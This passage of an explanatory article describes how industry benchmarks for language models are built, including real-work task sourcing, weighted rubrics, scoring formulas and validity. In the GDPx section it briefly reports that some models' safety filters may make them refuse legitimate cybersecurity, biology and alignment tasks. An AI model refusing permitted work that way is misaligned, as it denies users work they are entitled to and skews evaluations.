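# How industry benchmarks for language models are designed: real work tasks, scoring beyond accuracy and expert review

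## What an industry benchmark is and where its design rules come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Most current benchmarks test language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. Some test agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as files, a browser or a code interpreter. Since every system gets the same tasks and scoring, a difference in scores ought to reflect a difference between the systems. Developers use the results to find weaknesses and advertise progress, and companies consult them before buying. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into general ones, those for a particular field and those for a particular concern such as safety.

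An industry benchmark tests a language model on tasks that represent the work of a profession or sector. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found such benchmarks concentrated in medicine, law, finance and programming, with almost none for manufacturing or agriculture.

A work task, unlike a typical exam question, can have more than one acceptable answer. In one LegalBench question, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the contract is governed by the common law or the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the American rules on the sale of goods. The prompt includes the rule, the right answer is "UCC", and a program can check it. Another task, from the legal AI company Harvey, appears in the *JudgmentBench* dataset (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It asks the model to revise the indemnification clause in a warrant agreement, which settles who pays for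 a certain kind of loss, so that it favours the client more. One lawyer might cap the client's liability and another might narrow the events that trigger it, and a senior colleague could accept either draft.

The revised clause is a work product, which is what a task must produce for the next person to use, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a working program. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) include that person in the definition. They consider an accurate figure without its source unfinished because a reviewer cannot verify it.

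### The first benchmarks in law, finance and software

*LegalBench* (Guha, Ho and colleagues, 2022) published 44 seed tasks from Stanford and invited lawyers and computer scientists to add more. A year later it had 162 tasks (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023). The project's web page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, credits 40 contributors from practice, law schools and legal organisations. They offered tasks they thought were "interesting", because the task exercises a kind of reasoning worth measuring, or "useful", because a lawyer might actually give the job to a model. The organisers checked each submission for legal correctness. However, 102 of the 162 tasks came from four existing datasets, covering contracts, merger agreements and posts to a legal advice forum.

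Guha and colleagues designed nearly all their tasks so that a program can grade them. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers, 35 are multiple choice, 8 involve sorting texts into several categories, and only 7 call for free text. For most tasks, the program gives credit only if the output matches a stored correct answer, called the reference answer. Plain accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other, so Guha and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is calculated by measuring accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaging the results. Suppose that 95 of 100 contract clauses give no right to audit the other party's books. A model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on those 95 clauses and 0% on the other five.

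For LegalBench's tasks on applying a rule to facts, a person with legal training read the explanations of three large models and marked each model separately for correctness and analysis. GPT-4 scored 82.2 for correctness and 79.7 for analysis, while GPT-3.5 scored 58.5 and 44.2. An explanation that restated the rule and named the right outcome could pass as correct but earn nothing for analysis because it never connected the two. Accuracy scores alone would not show this weakness.

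Matching also limited the subject matter. Guha and colleagues included only questions with objectively correct answers, and they warn that LegalBench does not help with matters on which "reasonable minds may differ".

*FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines 36 finance datasets covering 24 tasks, from finding company names in regulatory filings to trading stocks. Computer scientists and finance specialists built the suite together, mostly from existing data. Three new datasets make up 10.32% of the total. Domain experts wrote the instructions that turned older datasets into prompts for a language model.

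For 32 of the 36 datasets, the score depends on agreement with a stored label, phrase or number, such as a label marking a headline as positive or a borrower as a good credit risk. Three datasets call for longer text, which Xie and colleagues scored by its similarity to a reference text, using measures such as ROUGE, which counts shared wording. In a new dataset of news summaries, the reference is the article's headline, so a fuller and better summary could score lower because it is unlike a headline.

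Stock trading was the exception, because Xie and colleagues judged it by profit and risk. GPT-4 earned an average return of 28.19% across ten stocks, while buying and holding them lost 4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about ±25 percentage points for GPT-4 and ±22 for buying and holding, and ten stocks are too few to tell which did better.

FinBen's results also give a good reason not to rely on any single measure. On one fraud-detection dataset, the model FinGPT had a perfect F1 score of 1.00 but a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.00. F1 combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, while the Matthews coefficient is zero when predictions carry no information about the truth. A model can get both results by calling every transaction honest, if the F1 calculation gives the larger class most of the weight. Xie and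 colleagues report that weaker models tended to put every case into one class.

Unlike lawyers and bankers, software developers could check open-ended work by running it. *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects' users and programmers wrote the problem reports and fixes in the ordinary course of their work, and a program grades the model's changes by running tests on the edited code.

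### From fixed answers to judged work products

A benchmark that scores responses against stored answers can only include tasks that have such answers. In *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation*, an IBM project, Zhang, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024) gathered 25 public datasets from finance, law, climate and cyber security, and left out every dataset without reference answers. This rule excludes tasks such as redrafting a clause or writing a memo.

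Yang and colleagues describe how legal evaluation moved away from this as researchers began to study realistic work products and turned to expert assessment, often inside companies. Harvey compiled its BigLaw Bench in 2024. Lawyers who had practised at large firms wrote its 100 tasks to resemble litigation and deal work. Each task has a prompt, any documents needed, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading that task. Each criterion is a checkable statement that the grader marks as met or not met. BigLaw Bench criteria add points for substance, structure and style, and deduct points for invented or irrelevant material.

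The main alternative is blinded pairwise comparison, in which an expert ranks two work products without knowing who or what made them. OpenAI's GDPval, which spans many occupations, works this way. With either method, a language model, called a model grader, can do some or all of the marking in place of a human expert. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Work Agents* that one assignment may produce several outputs that must agree and be checked together, such as an updated workbook, a report and changes to business records.

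Finance benchmarks also use detailed grading criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial problems, 182 experts wrote 19,356 criteria. *FinProBench* (2026) derives its criteria from documents that finance professionals have produced. It accepts a criterion such as whether an answer "lists volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio, and Beta", but rejects "the analysis is deep and thorough" because nobody could verify it. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) applies its grading method to whole financial models that agents have built.

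The change is recent. *PLawBench* (2026) compares nine legal benchmarks, including LegalBench, and only PRBench and PLawBench itself have detailed rubrics. Wang and colleagues divide the history of benchmarks across all professions into three periods: exam questions until early 2023, single steps of work later that year, and whole workflows from 2024. In practice, the periods overlap. SWE-bench, one of their examples of the workflow period, appeared in October 2023, two months after the full LegalBench. Fixed-answer tests also remain in use, and *Thomson* (2026) reports its model's results on LegalBench alongside PRBench and Harvey's benchmark for legal agents.

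### The three shared rules

The better-established benchmarks in law, finance and engineering tend to share three design rules:

- Take tasks from real work. A task should reproduce a job that people in the occupation do, with the materials they would have and the work product they would owe.
- Score more than accuracy. The marking should cover the other qualities that make the work usable, such as completeness, sound reasoning and traceable sources.
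- Have experts review tasks and results, with statistics to back them. Qualified people should check the tasks and the marking scheme before release and the grades afterwards, and the makers should publish figures such as inter-rater agreement, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same output.

Recent benchmarks apply these rules, sometimes loosely. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) requires every task to come from the actual routines of professionals, and a committee of experts then checks the reference outputs. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts in eight professional domains helped to review 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria. Of the 406 tasks in the final version, 394 have expert feedback on record and 12 have only a review by a model. Its developers also changed some tasks and criteria after the experts had approved them, without another round of human review.

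These rules are a generalisation from many separate papers. No organisation has published them as a standard, and standards bodies have only begun work on related topics. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and asked for comments on a voluntary draft. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly does not cover how to build evaluations. Hua and colleagues attribute weak reporting in this area to a lack of guidelines specific to knowledge work, and Yang and colleagues find no settled standard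 even for grading legal output.

Commercial interests also shaped the rules. JudgmentBench has an author from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, and another from Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models. Scale AI, which made PRBench, also sells expert-written data. IBM's own Granite models were among the 13 that Zhang and colleagues compared, and OpenAI sells the kind of model that GDPval measures. A company that supplies expert labour gains when customers believe that good evaluation needs a lot of it. The belief may still be right, but the company's interest in it is a reason to want the underlying tasks and grades made public. Many of them are private. Harvey, for example, has released 30 of its 100 BigLaw Bench tasks through JudgmentBench.

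### Validity and maturity

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the ability it is claimed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, argues that weak construct validity leads to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research, and provides a checklist for benchmark makers. The concept comes from educational testing. Hua and colleagues borrow the psychologist Samuel Messick's point that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test, and Michael Kane's idea of a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. A high score on LegalBench's audit-clause task is good evidence that a model can recognise audit clauses. To conclude that it can review a contract, one would also need evidence that it finds such clauses in a long document and notices when one is missing.

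*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Makers of legal benchmarks often take their reference answers from the information that courts publish with each decision, and sometimes the text given to the model contains the same answer. A high score then shows that the model can find a phrase, even if the task's name suggests legal understanding. The paper's audit uses a keyword search to see how many answers can be recovered without a model, and reruns the same model on the same documents with the label names removed.

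Even a sound score may cover only part of the job. Hua and colleagues distinguish the required work product from the evaluated result, which is the part the tests or rubric check. In all three knowledge-work benchmarks they analysed, including GDPval, the evaluated result was narrower than the required work product.

No body certifies benchmarks as mature, and the term has no agreed meaning. Reasonable signs of maturity seem to be reuse by others, published errors, revisions, and a human baseline, which is the score qualified people get on the same tasks. LegalBench does well on reuse. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, counts it among the most widely used legal benchmarks, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research catalogue lists 176 citations of *LegalBench* in the Scopus database. FinBen was the basis for a competition with 12 teams at a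 2024 workshop.

Published errors are a good sign, because they show that outsiders have checked the benchmark. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) rescores outputs to measure the effect of a fault that others had already reported in LegalBench's parsing, the step in which a program picks the answer out of a model's reply. Revision has gone furthest in software, where OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified. It addresses faults listed in *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), including overly specific tests and vague problem descriptions. FinBen's tasks use English texts and American market data, and several FinBen researchers joined Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025) to build a successor, *MultiFinBen*, which adds more languages and material other than text.

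Human baselines are harder to find. In their main results, Guha and colleagues compare twenty language models with one another, while Xie and colleagues compare theirs with traditional methods and a buy-and-hold strategy. GPT-4 averaged 89.9 on LegalBench's tasks about the legal outcome of a set of facts, and GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0. A reader can't tell from these scores whether a junior lawyer would have scored 85 or 99.

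## Choosing tasks from real work

Benchmarks based on real work can differ greatly depending on where their tasks come from. One team may use economic statistics to find the occupations that matter most, while another may ask professionals to submit finished projects or collect jobs that clients have already paid for. The source determines whose work counts towards the score. The designers then have to adapt each assignment so that a model can attempt it without help, which often removes part of what made the job hard.

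### Sampling the economy

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark built from economic statistics. It aims to measure what AI can do before the effects appear in figures on growth or adoption, which can trail a new technology by decades. It starts with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Together they make up about three quarters of the economy.

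They then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and ranked the occupations in each sector by total pay, the number of workers multiplied by their average earnings. The top five mainly digital occupations in each sector went into the benchmark, but one sector supplied only four, so there are 44 occupations instead of 45. A large occupation with modest salaries can rank above a small one with high salaries. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants, for example, qualified with $37.87 billion in total pay.

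To decide whether an occupation is mainly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. They had GPT-4o label every task as digital or not. O*NET also rates most tasks for frequency, importance and relevance, so the researchers put these ratings on a common scale and averaged them to score each task. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total score. Suppose an occupation has three tasks scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first two are digital. Its digital share is 1.5 out of 2.0, or 75%. O*NET had no ratings for some occupations, including software developers and project management specialists. For those, the researchers scored each task by how often it appears in the database's sub-occupations.

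Some of the occupations that passed, such as registered nurses and supervisors of police and detectives, are jobs few people would call digital. GDPval tests only the computer work in these jobs, so a high score on the nursing tasks is not evidence about bedside care.

Despite its name, GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks regardless of its economic size, with 30 each in the full set of 1,320 and five each in the public "gold" subset of 220. A plain average over the tasks therefore counts general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion a year in total, the same as concierges, who earn $1.8 billion.

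Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed to the full set. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work, supplied any files, and produced the work product that models would have to match.

OpenAI's models screened each submission for faults such as a missing attachment or a task that seemed to need only five minutes. Human reviewers then checked it in at least three stages. A generalist confirmed that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it from the material supplied. Another expert then worked with the writer on revisions until the task was good enough. Each task had five human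 reviews on average. Most reviewers had started as task writers in the same pool, so they may have shared the writers' idea of a good task. Experts rated the full set 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness, although the lowest-rated task scored 1.

Patwardhan and colleagues say the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. This figure is rough because the experts reported their own times and reviewers then corrected them. For the public subset, one table gives a mean of 9.49 hours, while the analysis of speed and cost uses 404 minutes (6.7 hours). A few very long tasks also raise the average. In the full set, the median is 4 hours and the longest task took 605 hours. Models did best against the human experts on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

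The sample also covers less work than its number of occupations suggests. GDPval's public subset touches 26 of the 41 broad activities into which O*NET sorts work, and 208 of 1,470 individual tasks, or 14%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, an extension for which Snorkel AI wrote 83 tasks covering 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The median GDPWorks task comes with six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. The added occupations were not chosen by their share of GDP.

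### Collecting finished projects

*Agents' Last Exam*, led from the University of California, Berkeley, depends on submissions. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) also began with O*NET, but they ignored economic rank. They used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to screen 1,016 O*NET entries for work whose main output is digital. They grouped the remaining 117 occupation codes by field, method and work product, then added four newer fields missing from the official classification, for a total of 55 subdomains in 13 domains. By their mapping, GDPval covers 16 of the 55.

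Professionals upload past projects that took them days or weeks. Each submission must include a description, the input files, the software, the expected output and a way of scoring it. Reviewers give each one a verdict like those at academic conferences, from "major revision" to "strong accept". Engineers turn the accepted projects into runnable tasks and test them. In the final review, the expert committee also checks the scoring limits and whether the agent has enough context. By October 2026 the pool held 1,490 task instances, 960 submitted by outside contributors and 530 commissioned by the organisers. The committee had not yet checked 323 of them.

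The rules exclude some real work on purpose. A submission must take an expert substantial time, and its output must be objectively checkable. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is nothing to check the result against. They accept a request to rebuild an existing game in a particular program, because a script can compare the copy with the original. A game studio is much more likely to need a new game designed than an existing one rebuilt.

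Open submission also makes a benchmark's tasks depend on who submits them. Most of the affiliations that Sun and colleagues list are universities, and the mix of tasks reflects this. Of the 122 public tasks in the current version, 26 are in the physical and life sciences and 2 are in law. Every subdomain in the full pool has at least one task, but one task is little evidence of a model's ability in that subdomain.

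Scores have risen quickly. In Sun and colleagues' main results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. No agent fully completed more than one of the 38 hardest. In July, the organisers' newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 152 tasks. In November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page had Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

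Part of that rise comes from a change of tasks. An archived leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam* shows Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on an earlier set of 147 tasks. Their scores rose by about 5 and 8 points, respectively, when the organisers cut the set to 122. A comparison between July and November therefore reflects both better models and what seem to be easier tasks.

The organisers publish only about a tenth of the pool, and they plan to rotate tasks between the public and private parts so that developers cannot train on everything. GDPval's public subset has been open since September 2025. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks, has tested models on new, private tasks that extend it. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's. The drop ranged from 13 to 27 points across the top five models on its leaderboard. Mercor's tasks may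 be harder, which would explain some of the gap, and Mercor has an interest in showing that private tasks are worth paying for. Still, the drops are too large for a buyer to accept the public scores without question.

Paid projects are better evidence that somebody wanted the work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance jobs from Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Because every job comes from a freelance site, the benchmark leaves out work that companies keep in-house.

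Other benchmark makers look for work that models get wrong. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, each author began with a workflow where leading models had failed them, then wrote the request as they would to a colleague. Three rounds of review followed. This method leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but a 20% score would not mean that models fail at 80% of spreadsheet work.

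### The case against sampling by GDP

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, object to the starting point of both GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam*. They consider it a mistake to build a general benchmark from GDP shares or from O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the sectors that gain most from the strongest models, not evenly from across the economy.

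Their own benchmark covers 11 domains: finance, law, quantitative trading, software engineering, chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate are the largest sectors in GDPval and together make up a quarter of US GDP.

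Fourteen companies that specialise in data for particular fields helped write the 206 tasks in GDPx. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

Much of this disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. Measuring how much of the country's office work AI could do requires a sample that includes estate agents and social workers, but a chip designer choosing between two expensive models doesn't need them. Kan and colleagues are right that an average over 44 occupations can hide the few where a better model is worth paying for. But their choice of domains depends on a forecast of where revenue will come from, and two of those domains, alignment and recursive self-improvement, are concerns of AI developers more than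 markets of their own.

Kan and colleagues also selected for difficulty. At launch, nearly every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks, so two of the 11 domains could not distinguish good models from poor ones. The November update adds a second ranking that gives partial credit in those domains. It also drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where a low score may reflect a refusal because some models' safety filters block them from attempting tasks. Kan and colleagues were pleased that their first ranking matched their own impressions of the models, but this is weak support for the ranking because they also chose the domains.

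### Skills and decisions

Benchmark designers must also decide how to divide up the work within a field. *LegalBench* sorts its tasks by type of legal reasoning, and FinBen groups existing datasets by the kind of problem they pose. In *FinRiskAtlas*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that skill lists drawn up by experts are useful. But they argue that a company deploys a model to make a particular decision with whatever information is on file at that moment, so a score for a skill such as "numerical reasoning" may not show which model to use.

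A team mostly from Ant International, a payments company, built a Chinese-language benchmark for the review of financial risk and compliance. Before testing any model, they defined each family of tasks by the ability it measures, the information the model may see, the decision it must make, the document it must produce and the scoring method. One case file can therefore supply tasks for several families, such as matching a company in the file to the right institution and grading the risk of the case.

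The benchmark has 42 families of questions on background knowledge and 11 on review operations such as these. Zhong and colleagues tested 33 model configurations and compared their rankings across operations. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of operations was 0.42, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. A company that picked the model with the best knowledge score could end up with one that scored as much as 18.01 points below the best model on a single operation.

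The 18 points are the worst case among 11 operations, and chance alone will reorder closely matched models. Even so, a correlation of 0.42 is low enough to make one overall finance score a poor guide to which model should do which job. O*NET-based sampling has a similar weakness, because its task descriptions are general and do not specify which documents a worker has when a decision is due.

### What tidying a task removes

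GDPval reviewers check whether a colleague could finish a task from the material supplied, so that a model does not lose marks because the task writer forgot to attach a document. But part of a professional's job is working out what the client needs and which records to trust, and a fully specified task does not test that.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that rely on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people. The prompt gives the full context, and the model produces its work in one go. The experts who graded the work rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified.

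GDPval also tests how much context helps by removing details from the prompts, such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts were on average 42% as long as the originals. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower on them, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. Because the experiment removed several kinds of help at once, it does not show which mattered most. It also used an earlier version of the public subset, so its results do not match GDPval's main ones.

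Surge AI, which also sells expert-made data, builds its benchmarks with less help in the prompt. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, describe 130 tasks in healthcare and finance in which the agent gets a short request and a folder of files. They counted words and files in their own tasks and in GDPval's public subset:

| | GDPval public subset | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance |
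|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of request (words) | 337.2 | 48.9 | 80.7 |
| Average number of input files | 1.19 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Average expert time (hours, estimated) | 6.7 | 13.6 | 16.6 |

The shortest healthcare request is a single sentence asking for a brief document for an upcoming "M&M", a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting. In a finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. The folder's 13 files include a share price quoted in South African cents but entered as rand, which makes a holding worth about $260,000 look like $26 million. A good answer identifies this error and doesn't wrongly flag another share, whose price looks odd because of a stock split.

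Finley and colleagues deliberately put irrelevant and outdated material in the folders. The chart in one nursing-home task includes fire-drill records. In another task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a screenshot of a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. These scores are low partly because of the messy folders and partly because an attempt passes only if it meets every one of its rubric's criteria, often more than 50. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, the same model would score 62.4% and 58.3%. The tasks are also about twice as long as GDPval's, by the authors' estimates. To measure the effect of the mess alone, researchers would need to run each task with both tidy and messy folders, just as Patwardhan and colleagues compared original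 and shortened prompts.

In October, Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026) extended the method to tax, with 50 environments, each made up of a request and its files. They contain 1,789 files, with a median of 30 and a maximum of 123 per environment. One environment includes a photograph of a handwritten receipt for goods bought for resale. In another, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, which affects where it may owe tax. Tax experts based the tasks on real workflows and wrote the supporting records, expected results and grading criteria. Each task then went through three layers of expert review.

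A realistic prompt can test whether a model warns the user about a risk they didn't ask about. In one task, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. Either date works, and saying so would answer her question. But if the sale slips past August 2027, she could lose the exclusion, and a good adviser would warn her. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the deadline in all five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none of five. A prompt that asked for the last safe date would have tested only recall of the rule.

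The best model on the tax tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and Surge AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. A tax attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for healthcare and finance, where the pass rule is stricter.

The mess in these benchmarks is still artificial, because the authors decide which distractions to add and reviewers confirm that the files contain enough to solve the task. The healthcare and finance tasks also require the agent to produce its best work without asking for clarification, whereas a junior accountant given a vague request would normally ask.

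Zhong and colleagues built a separate test, FinRisk-Ask, of when to ask for more evidence. They took 104 completed financial reviews, with identifying details removed, and stopped each one at points where the reviewer had either moved on or requested more evidence. This gave 680 test cases. In each, the model sees only what the reviewer had seen by then. The reviewer had asked for more in 583 cases, so a model that always asked would make the same choice 86% of the time. The main score therefore gives credit only when the model asks and its request matches a gap that experts confirmed from the evidence collected later. Models that asked more often were not necessarily better at asking for the right thing.

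## Scoring several qualities at once with rubrics

HELM, a project at Stanford University, was an early attempt to measure more than accuracy. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. They aimed to measure seven qualities in each scenario: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed to measure 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and quality.

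Other benchmarks had measured some of these qualities, but usually on separate datasets, such as toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it and accuracy on exam questions. Their results didn't show whether one quality came at the expense of another. Liang and colleagues measured the qualities on the same scenarios to reveal such trade-offs. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, higher accuracy was associated with worse calibration, while on the science questions of OpenBookQA it was associated with better calibration. Accuracy, robustness and fairness mostly rose and fell together, but there were exceptions. TNLG v2 had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text.

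HELM's seven measures are too general to show whether a tax memo mentions the filing deadline, a detail only some memos need. For work like this, benchmark designers write a separate rubric for each task.

### How experts write the criteria

*PRBench*, from Scale AI, has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. The law contributors have a law degree, and the finance contributors have a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment professionals, or at least six years of experience. Contributors write both the question and its rubric, and base the question on their own work or on what clients ask them. In about 30% of tasks, the contributor first talks with a model over several turns, and the rubric covers only the final reply.

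The writers follow five rules. Each criterion must be correct. It must test one thing, so that a grader never has to decide how to mark a response that meets only half of it. Most readers should agree on whether a response meets it. It must contain everything needed to mark it, so that a grader who has never heard of a court case can still check that the response cites it. Together, the criteria should cover everything in a perfect response without counting anything twice.

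One law task concerns a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer from his own driveway after the officer searched his house without a warrant. Prosecutors charged him with illegal wiretapping because the video had sound, and his lawyer wants a pretrial strategy. A response earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision on the right to film the police, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. It loses points for mentioning another case, *State v. Gerring*.

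This rubric also shows how hard the rules are to follow. Four of its criteria depend largely on one point, that the officer had no reasonable expectation of privacy, so a response that overlooks it loses marks on all four. In a finance task on keeping a bank's cash reserves above the legal minimum, one 10-point criterion requires the response to state four steps, and a response that states only three gets no points for it. The rule about testing one thing was meant to prevent this.

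Weights are whole numbers from −10 to +10, excluding 0. Before choosing a number, the writer picks one of six levels of importance, which Scale AI's researchers expected to make the weights more consistent:

| Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +8 to +10 | The response fails to address the question without it |
| +4 to +7 | Adds real depth or accuracy but is not strictly required |
| +1 to +3 | A helpful extra |
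| −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or irrelevant tangent |
| −4 to −7 | A significant error or misleading reasoning |
| −8 to −10 | An error that makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

A second expert reviews and edits the task, and an automated check looks for criteria that break the rules. Independent experts then checked the finished rubrics and agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were justified. This is good evidence that few criteria are wrong, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete, because the experts were judging existing criteria and could easily overlook missing ones.

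Each criterion also belongs to a category. Law and finance share four: following instructions, practical utility, handling uncertainty and supplemental insight. Finance adds financial accuracy, disclosure of risks and regulations, and "process transparency and auditability", which means showing formulas, steps and sources so that a colleague can check the work. Law adds legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, procedural correctness, and disclosure of risks and ethical limits. Accuracy is one of seven categories in finance and one of eight in law.

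### Turning criteria into a score

A model grader does the marking. (In Scale AI's tests, it agreed with experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.) A response's score is then:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a mistake, and a response that makes the mistake gets a lower numerator in its score. A model's overall score is its average across tasks, limited to between 0 and 1. The limit applies only to the average, so a very bad response can score below zero and lower the average.

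Suppose a task has four criteria worth +10, +6, +3 and −8, the last of which penalizes a mistake. The positive weights add up to 19. A response that meets only the first two criteria and makes the mistake earns 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 points, so it scores 8/19, or 0.42.

To compare categories, PRBench uses a second formula, min-normalised scoring, which divides a response's distance above the worst possible total by the distance from worst to best. The worst total here is −8 and the best is 19, a range of 27 points. The same response is 16 points above the worst, so it scores 16/27, or 0.59. DAYJOB's healthcare and finance scores use a third approach, all-pass grading. This response fails under that rule because it misses one criterion and makes the mistake.

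| Response | Standard score | Min-normalised score | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three, no mistake | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Meets +10 and +6, no mistake | 0.84 | 0.89 | Fail |
| Meets all three, makes the mistake | 0.58 | 0.70 | Fail |
| Meets +10 only, no mistake | 0.53 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Meets +10 and +6, makes the mistake | 0.42 | 0.59 | Fail |
| Blank page | 0.00 | 0.30 | Fail |

The standard score gives credit for everything useful in a response, so useful material can make up for a serious error. PRBench defines a mistake worth −8 as one that makes a response invalid. Yet the response that makes this mistake and meets all the other criteria scores 0.58, while a shorter, correct response that covers only the essential point scores 0.53.

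Min-normalised scoring is equivalent to rewriting each penalty as a reward for avoiding the mistake. If the −8 criterion became "does not make the mistake" and was worth +8, the standard formula would also give 16/27. Scores therefore depend less on how a criterion is phrased. Min-normalised scoring also works when a task has only negative criteria in some category, where the standard formula would divide by zero. The drawback is that a blank response scores 0.30 because it avoids the mistake. The two formulas always rank responses to a single task in the same order, but they can rank two models differently over many tasks, because a task with heavy penalties can lower the standard average much more.

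All-pass grading doesn't let strengths offset errors, but it also ignores the weights, so a response that meets every criterion except a helpful extra gets the same failing grade as a blank page.

Some benchmarks combine partial credit with a gate, a rule that caps or fails a score when the work breaks one essential requirement. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, describes two examples in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, a change to a program scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, an agent earns credit for each objective it completes but scores zero if it breaks a guardrail. A gate suits work where a few kinds of error are unacceptable, provided that experts can agree on which ones.

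### What a total hides

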